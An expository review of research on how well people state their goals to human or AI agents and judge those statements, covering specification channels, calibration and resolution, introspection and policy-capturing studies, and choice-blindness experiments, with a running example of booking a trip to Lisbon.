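# How well people judge their own ability to specify their goals

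## What it means to judge how well one has stated a goal

People who give a task to another person or a machine have to state what they want in a form the recipient can act on. A manager writes a brief, a patient answers a doctor's questions, and a user of a language model types a request. Researchers in psychology, economics, decision analysis and computer science have studied how good such statements are and, less directly, whether the people who make them can tell how good they are. This matters because people can add to an incomplete brief or ask to see a draft, but they probably won't if they think the brief is complete.

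Suppose a consultant emails an assistant to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon, asking for flights out on Wednesday and back at the end of the week that aren't too expensive. The consultant's goal is to arrive rested enough to give a talk, spend no more than the employer will repay, and be home for a birthday on Saturday. The email is a statement of that goal, but it leaves out the talk and the birthday. The consultant also has an opinion of the email, such as 90% confidence that it will lead to a good trip. The consultant has also acted on a view about which way of conveying the goal works best, by writing the email rather than forwarding last year's itinerary or asking for three options.

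Having a goal, stating it, judging the statement and judging the means of stating it are distinct, and a person can succeed at one and fail at another. Someone may know exactly what they want but describe it badly, or describe it well and still worry about the description. Someone who is good at judging whether an email states their goal clearly may never notice that picking from three options would have worked better.

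The consultant here is the principal, the person or group whose goals another agent, human or machine, should serve. The email is a specification channel, a form in which a principal conveys a goal. "Nothing too expensive" is an articulated preference, which is the preference as the person states it. It may differ from the preference that guides their choices or the one they would accept on reflection.

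Principals never think to state some of what they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes a principal's immediate desires and final goals from "background desiderata", the standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their final goals. Someone who wants a bug fixed expects the code to stay in the same programming language but would be unlikely to think of writing that down.

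*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares prompting a model to a manager delegating work. It distinguishes awareness of one's goals, the ability to break a task into parts and put it into words, and confidence in one's own prompt. A person writing to a senior colleague adopts the right tone without naming it, but has to name it when a model writes the email. Confidence is hard to adjust because a poor result could come from a vague prompt, the wrong settings, a system that is weak at the task, or chance variation in the output.

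A result that looks good can also mislead. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on incomplete briefs, reports that missing or ambiguous constraints lowered the rate of completed tasks by only 2.1 percentage points but compliance with the constraints by 73. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found something similar for agents that search the web and write up what they find. Dropping or obscuring one key detail of a query made many answers cover less of what the asker needed, but the precision of the citations did not change significantly.

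Repeating a request is not a reliable way to check whether it was fully specified, either. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), coding models each wrote ten programs for every incomplete task description in a set. All ten programs behaved alike for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. A principal who saw ten matching answers would have some reason to feel confident, and no sign that the description allowed another reading.

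### The channels

The main channels, with the trip as the example, are these:

- Written instructions describe the wanted result in words, as the email does.
- Formal rules set conditions that the agent must meet whatever else happens, such as a ceiling of €400.
- A reward function gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent looks for the outcome with the highest one.
- Demonstrations show the task done well, as when the consultant books one trip while the assistant watches.
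- Comparisons ask the principal to pick the better of two itineraries.
- Corrections change something that the agent has already begun.
- Ratings, or reward and punishment, approve or disapprove of what the agent did.
- Answers to questions leave it to the agent to decide what to ask about.
- Switching the agent off, or telling the assistant to stop, also conveys something about the goal.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many of these fit one mathematical description. Whatever the principal does counts as a choice $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things the principal could have done. A "grounding" function $\psi$ translates each option into behaviour by the agent. If $r$ is the reward the principal really intends, then

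$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c))\big)$$

so that options leading to better behaviour are more likely. The number $\beta$ stands for how reliably the principal picks the best option. Suppose one itinerary is worth 2 to the consultant and another is worth 1. With $\beta = 0$ the consultant picks at random, with $\beta = 1$ the better itinerary wins 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$ it wins 95% of the time. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch in this way.

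On this view, a hand-written reward function is only evidence about the goal, because its designer chose it for the behaviour it produced in the training situations. A sentence is also only evidence about the goal. "Do not go into the water" literally permits a robot to stand still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. How much a statement conveys therefore depends on what the recipient thinks the principal might have said instead, and a principal who judges only the statement leaves out the recipient's assumptions about those alternatives.

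When Jeon and colleagues combine several channels, they allow each its own $\beta$. A principal who chooses between channels thus needs some idea of how reliable they themselves are in each, and of how much each would tell the agent. The second part shifts over time. In the environments the three researchers tested, demonstrations taught the most early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons became the better choice later, for fine-tuning. The principal may have no good way of seeing which stage the agent has reached. (A learning system can also treat the choice of channel as evidence about the goal, which they call "meta-choice".)

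### Calibration and resolution

Metacognitive accuracy is how closely people's judgement of their performance matches their actual performance. It has two parts, and a made-up example shows the difference. A consultant writes down how likely each of ten briefs is to succeed before sending it, and five of them succeed.

| Briefs | Confidence in each (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five that succeeded | 95, 90, 85, 80, 75 | 85 |
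| Five that failed | 90, 80, 75, 70, 60 | 75 |
| All ten | | 80 |

Calibration is whether average confidence equals the success rate. Here average confidence is 80% and the success rate is 50%, so the person is overconfident by 30 points. Resolution is whether confidence is higher when the person is right than when they are wrong. Here it averages 85% when they are right and 75% when they are wrong, a difference of 10 points. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls this difference "discrimination" and uses "resolution" for a correlation between confidence and success. The correlation it uses is gamma, which is calculated by pairing every success with every failure. The success had the higher confidence in 18 of the 25 pairs and the lower in 4, with 3 ties, so gamma is (18 − 4) / (18 + 4), or about 0.64.

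Either part can be good while the other is bad. If the consultant lowered every figure by 30 points, average confidence would match the success rate and the 10-point difference would remain. A colleague who wrote "50%" on every brief would also have perfect calibration, but the figures wouldn't help anyone decide which brief to rewrite. In the opposite case, described by Fleming and Lau (2014) in *How to measure metacognition*, a person gets 60% of questions right and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. Average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high, but anyone who learned the pattern could pick out every error.

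Forecasters often use a single figure, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure; lower is better). It splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = O + C - R$$

$O$ depends only on how often the person succeeds, $C$ is the calibration error, and $R$ is the resolution. For the consultant, the sum is 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.30. The colleague who always writes "50%" has the same success rate, and the sum is 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25. The colleague gets the better score even though they can't tell a good brief from a bad one.

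It is even worse to ask people only one overall question afterwards, such as what share of items they got right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* lists this as an accepted way to measure calibration, but Fleming and Lau point out that one rating cannot separate a general habit of rating oneself highly from an inability to recognize one's errors. If the consultant says at the end of the year that eight of the ten briefs worked when only five did, the answer doesn't show whether the consultant could have identified the failures.

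Difficulty also makes comparisons harder to interpret, because people look better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when the task is easy. At the extreme, someone who is only guessing gets some answers right by chance and has no way to tell which ones. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend comparing a person's resolution with the best anyone could manage at that level of performance. If people seem worse at spotting their bad rules than their bad examples, the reason may just be that rules are harder to write.

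### Choosing a channel needs a ranking

For a principal, choosing a channel is a different problem from judging how good a given brief is. Suppose that emails to the assistant produce a good trip 60% of the time and forwarded itineraries 40% of the time. One consultant believes the figures are 90% and 70%. Both beliefs are 30 points too high, so the consultant is badly calibrated but still correctly picks email. Another consultant believes the figures are 45% and 55%. These beliefs are right on average, since both they and the true rates average 50%, but this consultant picks the itinerary, which is 20 points less likely to produce a good trip.

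Evidence that people are overconfident or well calibrated, however strong, therefore does not show how well they choose their channels. Even good resolution across emails is weak evidence that they choose well, because a person can tell a clear email from a muddled one without knowing how emails compare with examples.

If one channel takes more effort than the other, the principal needs to know how much better one works, as well as which one. An error of 30 points shared by both estimates still cancels out. Calibration matters when the principal decides whether to check. A consultant who overestimates success by 30 points, and skips the follow-up call whenever success seems at least 80% likely, will skip it for an email that works 60% of the time.

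### What counts as the true goal

The table of ten briefs counts five as successes, but it is not obvious who would know which five succeeded. A booking can match every detail in the email and still ruin the birthday. The consultant may be pleased with the ticket on the day it arrives and regret it a month later. Each way of scoring gives a different success rate, and so a different figure for overconfidence.

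No study observes a person's true goal directly, so researchers score the stated goal against a reference standard that stands in for the true one. If people form some preferences only while answering the question (constructed preferences), there may be no prior goal for the standard to stand in for. Economists face a version of this problem because people's choices reflect both their interests and their mistakes. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) review six ways of inferring people's real interests from behaviour and reports, and conclude that none is ideal and that researchers should treat them as complementary.

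One common standard is a set of weights fitted to a person's choices. The researcher shows the consultant several dozen itineraries that vary in price, departure time and number of stops, records the choices, and uses a statistical model to estimate how much each attribute counted. The researcher can then compare these weights with the ones the consultant reports. The model can miss an attribute that the researcher left out, and its weights reflect the consultant's errors as well as preferences. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees were enrolled when they had to sign up, and 86% to 96% when they had to opt out. Enrollment depended so heavily on the default that it would be odd to read either figure as a measure of what the employees valued.

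A person's choices can also be inconsistent over time. For example, someone might give half weight to anything that is not immediate. A task takes effort they value at −4 and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. When they plan it well ahead, both values are halved and the task looks worth doing (−2 + 3 = 1). When it is time to act, only the benefit is halved, so the task no longer looks worth doing (−4 + 3 = −1). Weights fitted to the plan would therefore differ from weights fitted to the act, even for the same person.

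Recognised objectives, which are those a person failed to list but accepts as their own, avoid the need for a model. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for a decision, tick everything that mattered to them on a master list, and then match the ticked items to their own lists. Ticked items with no match were the recognised objectives.

The researchers wrote the master lists, so the method misses any objective that neither they nor the participant thought of. People might also tick objectives because they sound sensible, which would make their own lists look less complete than they were. Bond and colleagues included a bogus objective in one of their rating tasks to check attention, and participants gave it only 2.9 on a nine-point scale, which is some reassurance. Loose matching has the opposite effect, making a person's own list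 look more complete than it was. One participant, for example, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to an item about making networking contacts.

The standard most people would think of first is later judgement, such as asking the consultant after the trip how well the goal was stated. There is good reason to trust experience. Beshears and colleagues cite data in which new credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, probably by mistake rather than by preference. But the later judge may have acquired new goals, or may be influenced by the weather in Lisbon. What people say on reflection also may not match what they do. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said that they saved too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did.

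The remaining standard is a task with an objectively checkable answer. The experimenter sets the goal, the participant conveys it, and a test checks whether the result meets it. The agent benchmarks work roughly like this, since they score results against a complete brief, but there the researchers chose which details to leave out and no participant judged anything. Scoring is far less open to dispute than with the other standards. Such a task can measure how well people state a goal and how well they judge their statement. But because participants are given the goal, it can't measure whether they would have thought of details like the birthday themselves.

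## Experiments comparing the reasons people report with the reasons their choices show

When a principal tells an assistant that price matters most, they are describing how they make choices. Psychologists have tested such descriptions in two ways. Some change one feature of a situation, measure whether it alters people's choices, and ask people whether it influenced them. These experiments made many psychologists doubt that people know their own reasons. Others record dozens of choices by the same person, estimate how much each attribute counted, and compare the estimates with what the person says. These studies suggest that people know their reasons better than the first kind implied, though under narrower conditions.

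### Reasons for choices that experimenters influenced

Much of the doubt about the reasons people report goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, and many seemed to find the question very odd.

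In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then did a word association task in which they named, for example, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers (Tide, in this case) from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had said Tide, students explained that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could still recall them.

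People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it increased the passage's impact. Other students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise didn't change their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of them.

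Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, using theories common in their culture, rather than by introspection. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party thinks about why people generally enjoy parties and answers "I liked the people", perhaps after checking that nobody they strongly dislike was there. On this account, people are often right because the plausible cause is often the real one. They are wrong when the real cause is hard to notice or seems implausible, such as a stocking's position on a table.

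If people use general theories to explain their own judgments, an outsider with the same theories should explain those judgments just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Different versions mentioned or left out her good looks, her excellent academic record, a coffee she had spilled on the interviewer's desk and a serious car accident, and some of the women expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered the same questions from a one-line description of each factor.

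| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with the true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what should count, but knew next to nothing about what had affected the other three ratings. The observers were as accurate as the participants on all four, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts a person's report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

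### Problems with the evidence

Nisbett and Wilson listed several weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. People who blamed the noise may have been saying what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. A factor can also affect a choice without being the main reason for it, so someone who names another reason may be right.

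The detergent study shows how serious that last problem is. If 10% of students give the expected answer without the word pair and 20% give it with the pair, about half of those who gave it after seeing the pair would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be an accurate explanation. The experimenters could estimate how many people the pair had influenced, but not which ones. They divided the number who acknowledged an influence by the estimated number influenced, and got ratios from 0% to 244% depending on the word. For some words, far more people said the pair had influenced them than it probably had.

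Averaging causes a similar difficulty in the study of the job applicant. Each participant read only one version of the file, so the study couldn't measure how the coffee affected any one person, and the correlations in the table compare group averages. Suppose that good looks sway one participant and put off another, and both know it. Their reports cancel out in the average, so the participants appear to know no more than the observers. The study is good evidence that people share theories about what influences judgments, but much weaker evidence that individuals lack private knowledge of how they differ from others.

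Psychologists also disputed the timing of these reports. In *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, Hurlburt (1990) took the argument between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarized positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended the reports people give when they think aloud during a task. Nisbett and Wilson had questioned people afterwards, though only seconds or minutes later, and they conceded that interrupting people or coaching them to pay attention might produce better answers.

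The article became famous without producing much direct follow-up. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but could find no research program that continued it. (Their own work was on choice blindness, in which people give reasons for choices they never made.)

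### Policy capturing

Policy capturing produces fitted weights for one person at a time. The "policy" is the person's rule for turning attributes into a decision, which researchers can infer from ratings as well as choices. They arrange the options so that the attributes vary independently. If cheap flights always left at dawn, researchers couldn't tell whether a traveller chose them for the price or the departure time. The closer the fitted weights are to the ones the person reports, the better the person's self-insight.

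Suppose the consultant with the trip to Lisbon chooses one itinerary from each of 40 pairs. The two itineraries in a pair differ in price, departure time, number of stops and airline, and either one can have the advantage on each attribute. The researcher balances the pairs so that any two advantages fall on the same itinerary half the time. A simple linear model then gives each advantage a weight equal to the share of choices that went with it minus the share that went against it. The consultant takes the cheaper itinerary 32 times out of 40, so the weight for price is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Afterwards the consultant divides 100 points among the four attributes.

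| Attribute | Choices that went with it (of 40) | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 32 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Departure time | 26 | 0.30 | 45 |
| Stops | 24 | 0.20 | 15 |
| Airline | 20 | 0.00 | 10 |

If $f_i$ is the fitted weight of attribute $i$, $s_i$ is the reported weight, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 \,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}} = \frac{7.0}{\sqrt{0.1875 \times 750}} \approx 0.59$$

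This correlation is fairly high, even though price mattered twice as much to the consultant as departure time, which the consultant believed mattered most. An assistant who followed the reported weights would book some trips the consultant would have turned down.

Early studies of this kind mostly used professionals. Clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and stockbrokers rated shares from figures such as earnings ratios. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the studies in 1971 and concluded, as quoted by Nisbett and Wilson, that they "all found serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights". Nisbett and Wilson found it more striking that almost all the studies also found some agreement. They attributed this agreement to training, since a broker who had learned how to weigh earnings could state the rule without having examined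 any shares. To rule this out, they suggested asking brokers for their weights before they saw any shares, or asking how a typical broker would weigh them.

Reilly and Doherty got a more favourable result by showing people several fitted policies, including their own and other people's. Many could pick out their own. Recognizing a policy may well be easier than putting numbers on one. If so, some of the discrepancies in the early studies came from asking people for numbers.

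### A larger test, with observers

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) identified another problem with the early work. Researchers had assumed that everyone chooses by weighing all the attributes and adding them up. The fitted weights would be wrong for anyone who used a shortcut, and that person might seem to lack self-insight only because the model was wrong.

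Their five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed. The choosers each made 100 choices between two options, which they saw side by side in a table of nine attributes. In two of the studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. In a third they were real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Afterwards, participants reported how much each attribute had counted and whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

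- deciding on a single attribute;
- giving equal weight to every attribute that counted at all;
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much.

Combining these in every possible way, including using none, gives six methods of choosing. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people had fully weighed everything.

| | Homes (same pairs for everyone) | Homes (new pairs for each person) | Films |
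|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who reported exactly the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have produced the right method about 17% of the time. The correlations for weights are high by the standards of earlier research, but people who decided on one attribute could have inflated them, an objection the second row of the table addresses. About half of the people choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, decided this way. Their fitted weights are 1 on that attribute and 0 on the other eight, so they get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Even an inaccurate report can produce a perfect correlation. If someone looked only at size but gave it 40 points and the other eight attributes 7.5 each, the correlation would still be 1,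 because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

Leaving these people out lowered the averages by only about 0.05. Much of the remaining correlation might still come from people knowing which attributes they ignored, so Morris and colleagues also looked at just the three attributes with the highest weights for each person. The correlations were then 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. People therefore had a good idea of how their main reasons ranked when choosing homes, but a rather rough one when choosing films.

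Specialists expected a lower correlation than the study of homes found. Morris and colleagues described the study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest prediction. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The 147 specialists as a group also predicted that 36% of people would report exactly the right method, which was very close to the actual share.

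The observers provided the stricter test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each saw all 100 choices made by one chooser, pressed the same buttons, and then tried to report that person's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, they earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at about 0.63 and 0.32. This is evidence against the claim that people know no more about their reasons than an observer would, at least for choices like these.

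Morris and colleagues think people most likely know their weights through introspection, but they don't claim to have proved it. A participant who decided early on to go for the biggest home could have simply remembered that decision. Nisbett and Wilson had always accepted that people have private knowledge of their intentions, what they were attending to, and some of their unusual likes and dislikes. Morris and colleagues also looked for signs that choosers were relying on theories about themselves, and found none. Observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and gender did no better than other observers, and choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films did no better than other choosers. Whatever the explanation, the practical point for a principal is that people could say something about their weights that another person who had watched 100 of their choices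 could not.

### What the test left out

The conditions were close to ideal for accurate reports. The experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it. A table on the screen showed every attribute that could matter, and the form where participants reported their weights listed them again. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would report accurately when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, as all nine attributes were. Such a list would never have included a stocking's position on the table. Because the researchers supplied the complete list, the test can't detect an omission like the birthday missing from the consultant's email.

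Outside a laboratory, people seldom see their options' attributes listed in a table. Participants in PRISM, a dataset of people's stated priorities and their ratings of language models, had to judge whole replies. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't explicitly listed. They also note that people may weigh attributes differently in an artificial task than when renting a real home, and that they may not want to know, or admit, what sways them when they choose between other people.

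The number of choices may matter too. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, warn that making a hundred or more choices tires people and pushes them towards simple rules, such as always looking at one attribute. Such rules are easy to report. In their own studies, each person made only 14 choices, each among three options with six attributes, and the model used data from the whole sample to make up for the smaller number of choices. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was around 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and dating profiles, much lower than the 0.80 and 0.86 that Morris and colleagues found for homes.

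Most of that difference could come from how the two teams calculated the correlation. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine weights with that person's nine reports. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who gave it more weight than others also reported giving it more weight. For example, three travellers could have fitted weights for price, departure time and stops of 50/35/15, 60/30/10 and 70/20/10, and all report 60/30/10. Each traveller's report would have a correlation above 0.96 with their own fitted weights, but because the reports are identical, nobody could tell from them who cares most about price. If an assistant already knows what travellers usually want, the useful part of an instruction is how this traveller differs from the rest, and Cash and Oppenheimer's method better measures whether people can report such differences.

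The same two researchers studied school choice in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, also from 2024. The correlation between people's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.52 in a mixed group of 191 adults and 0.54 among 202 parents of high-school-aged children, so being a parent didn't noticeably help. Simulated choosers who followed their stated weights perfectly reached only 0.79 and 0.77, because estimating weights from 14 choices is imprecise. This imprecision explains part of the human shortfall, but a clear gap remained. In 16% of choices, the parents' stated weights favored a different school from their fitted weights.

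The statements are not the only source of that gap. In one of the studies in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge*, 239 people chose among homes and came back a day or so later to choose among new ones. Weights fitted to their choices in the first session predicted 93% of those choices, against 82% for stated weights. That comparison favors the fitted weights, which had been adjusted to match the choices they were predicting. For the new choices in the second session, stated weights did nearly as well as fitted ones, predicting 82% against 84%. Stated weights were also more stable from one session to the next, with an average correlation of 0.76 against 0.47 for fitted weights.

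### Whether people can tell how good their report is

Someone who knows that their account of their own reasons is unreliable can warn whoever relies on it, or add examples. Morris and colleagues found that the accuracy of individuals' accounts ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Differences in method, in how well the models fitted, and in how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. The researchers also tested participants' attention and reasoning and gave them questionnaires about introspection, including one on self-reflection and insight. None of these measures predicted accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so people who described themselves as insightful about their own minds were not reliably better at reporting how they had chosen.

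This result gives principals a reason not to trust their own instructions just because they consider themselves self-aware. It isn't decisive, because each person's score rested on only nine attributes and noise in the scores would hide a weak relationship. The questionnaire also measured how insightful people think they are in general, and someone who rates themselves highly may still doubt a particular report.

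Cash and Oppenheimer asked participants, after they had stated their weights, to rate their confidence that the weights reflected how they had chosen. Average confidence was between 78 and 82 out of 100 for homes, jobs, colleges and dating profiles. It was also 78 in a study of songs, where the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was only 0.39. Confidence therefore differed little between a subject where people's reports matched their choices fairly well and one where the match was weaker.

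These figures can't show overconfidence in the strict sense, because a confidence of 80 and a correlation of 0.5 are on different scales. High average confidence doesn't show resolution either, since that depends on whether the more confident people were also more accurate. People's confidence was stable, with ratings from the two sessions with homes correlating at 0.81. The distance between a person's stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.59 between those sessions. Some people may therefore be habitually sure of their reports whether or not a given report is accurate.

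Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel confident about their explanations when there are few possible causes and those causes are easy to notice, plausible, and familiar from similar occasions, whether or not any of them had an effect. People also rarely find out that they were wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress in their life, and can explain a good night's sleep in a stressful week as the result of exhaustion.

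For one of their choices, participants in the study of songs picked from descriptions of three real songs and then listened to all three, which gave them some of the feedback that people lack in ordinary life. Excluding ties, 40% had picked the song they went on to enjoy most, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Among those who picked wrongly, people whose stated weights were closer to their fitted weights tended to miss out on less enjoyment, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Descriptions based on tempo, length, decade and similar features may be a poor guide to how a song sounds, in which case even perfect knowledge of one's own weights would not have helped much.

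## Experiments on whether stated preferences stay fixed

Comparing what people say they want with what they choose works only if they want much the same thing both times. Psychologists and economists have found several reasons to doubt this. People sometimes defend choices they never made. Their preference between two options can depend on whether they choose between them or put a price on each, and they may answer the same moral question differently a few days apart. If goals shift this much, it isn't clear what a principal is judging when they assess a statement of their own goals.

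### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. The researchers called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

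People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and let anyone with suspicions pick out the photographs that might have been switched. Counting every possible detection, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. They noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones, and noticed slightly more when they had unlimited time to choose.

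Some of the explanations could not have been true. One participant who had chosen a blond woman said it was because of her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising the woman's smile while holding a photograph of a different, solemn woman. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations of real and false choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson, who mostly had to compare groups, the researchers could identify a particular person's explanation as wrong.

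The most direct evidence about self-judgement came from the interviews. Johansson and colleagues described a hypothetical experiment with swapped photographs to participants who had shown no sign of suspicion. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed the swaps in such an experiment.

### Moral and political opinions

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, which people may care about more than which of two strangers is more attractive. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. A slip of paper on the clipboard then came unstuck, exposing reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be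 permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of them to reversed statements.

Participants corrected roughly half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and three independent raters judged that 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

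Participants had also said how strong their moral opinions were in general, and those who claimed strong opinions were no more likely to correct a reversal. People did correct reversals more often when their original answer to the particular statement was near an end of the scale. This could partly be an artefact, because reversing a 9 turns it into a 1, but reversing a 6 only turns it into a 4, which is easier to overlook. Even when the original answers were at the very ends, people accepted 31% of the reversals.

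The Lund researchers repeated the experiment with voters before Sweden's 2010 election (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a summary score that put them in the wrong political camp. Again, those who said they were certain of their political views did no better. Participants' voting intentions also moved towards the false score, by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group.

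Argentine voters corrected a larger share of their altered answers. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) reversed 4,848 answers in an online survey, and participants left 55% of them uncorrected. Only 5% of participants then changed how they intended to vote, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be chance. In a smaller face-to-face version, nobody changed their voting intention, and some participants said the questions had missed what they really believed. People can therefore be wrong about what they said on particular issues without changing how they intend to vote.

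### Whether people miss the swaps or keep quiet

All these experiments relied on participants to report the swaps they noticed, but someone who notices a swap may assume that they pressed the wrong key, or may not want to accuse the experimenter of a trick.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two computer experiments in which the researchers swapped the pictures in eight of 30 trials. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the second, 23 people chose between faces. After each experiment, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked them to identify the switched pairs.

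| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps reported at the time or identified afterwards | 92% | 72% |

Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, even when they said nothing, which suggests they were surprised. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the first experiment. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway.

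This is strong evidence that people who don't report a swap may still have noticed it, but weaker evidence about how many people noticed in the original experiments. Eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than three, and a person who has just learned about the trick can guess which choices were swapped. In the experiment with faces, 44 of the 124 pairs that people picked out afterwards had not been switched. Johansson and colleagues had also looked for late detections and found few, but other researchers have found many. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half afterwards.

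Weak preferences are another possible explanation. A person who barely prefers one photograph may look at the other, decide it is just as good, and defend it sincerely. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice, and several participants said the pictures were too alike for it to matter. But indifference can't easily explain why people accepted reversals of their most extreme moral ratings.

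When people check a record of their own wishes, it may not matter much whether they miss an error or notice it and say nothing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies, a kind of judgement that companies use to train language models. For four of each person's 20 choices, the next page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one and asked for reasons. In 91% of these cases, the participant never said that it was the wrong reply. Nine people who had objected to none of the swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% is therefore best read as the share of swaps that went uncorrected, including some that participants had noticed. If a consultant asks for an evening flight and an assistant confirms "a morning flight, as you asked", the consultant's silence is only weak evidence that they wanted a morning flight.

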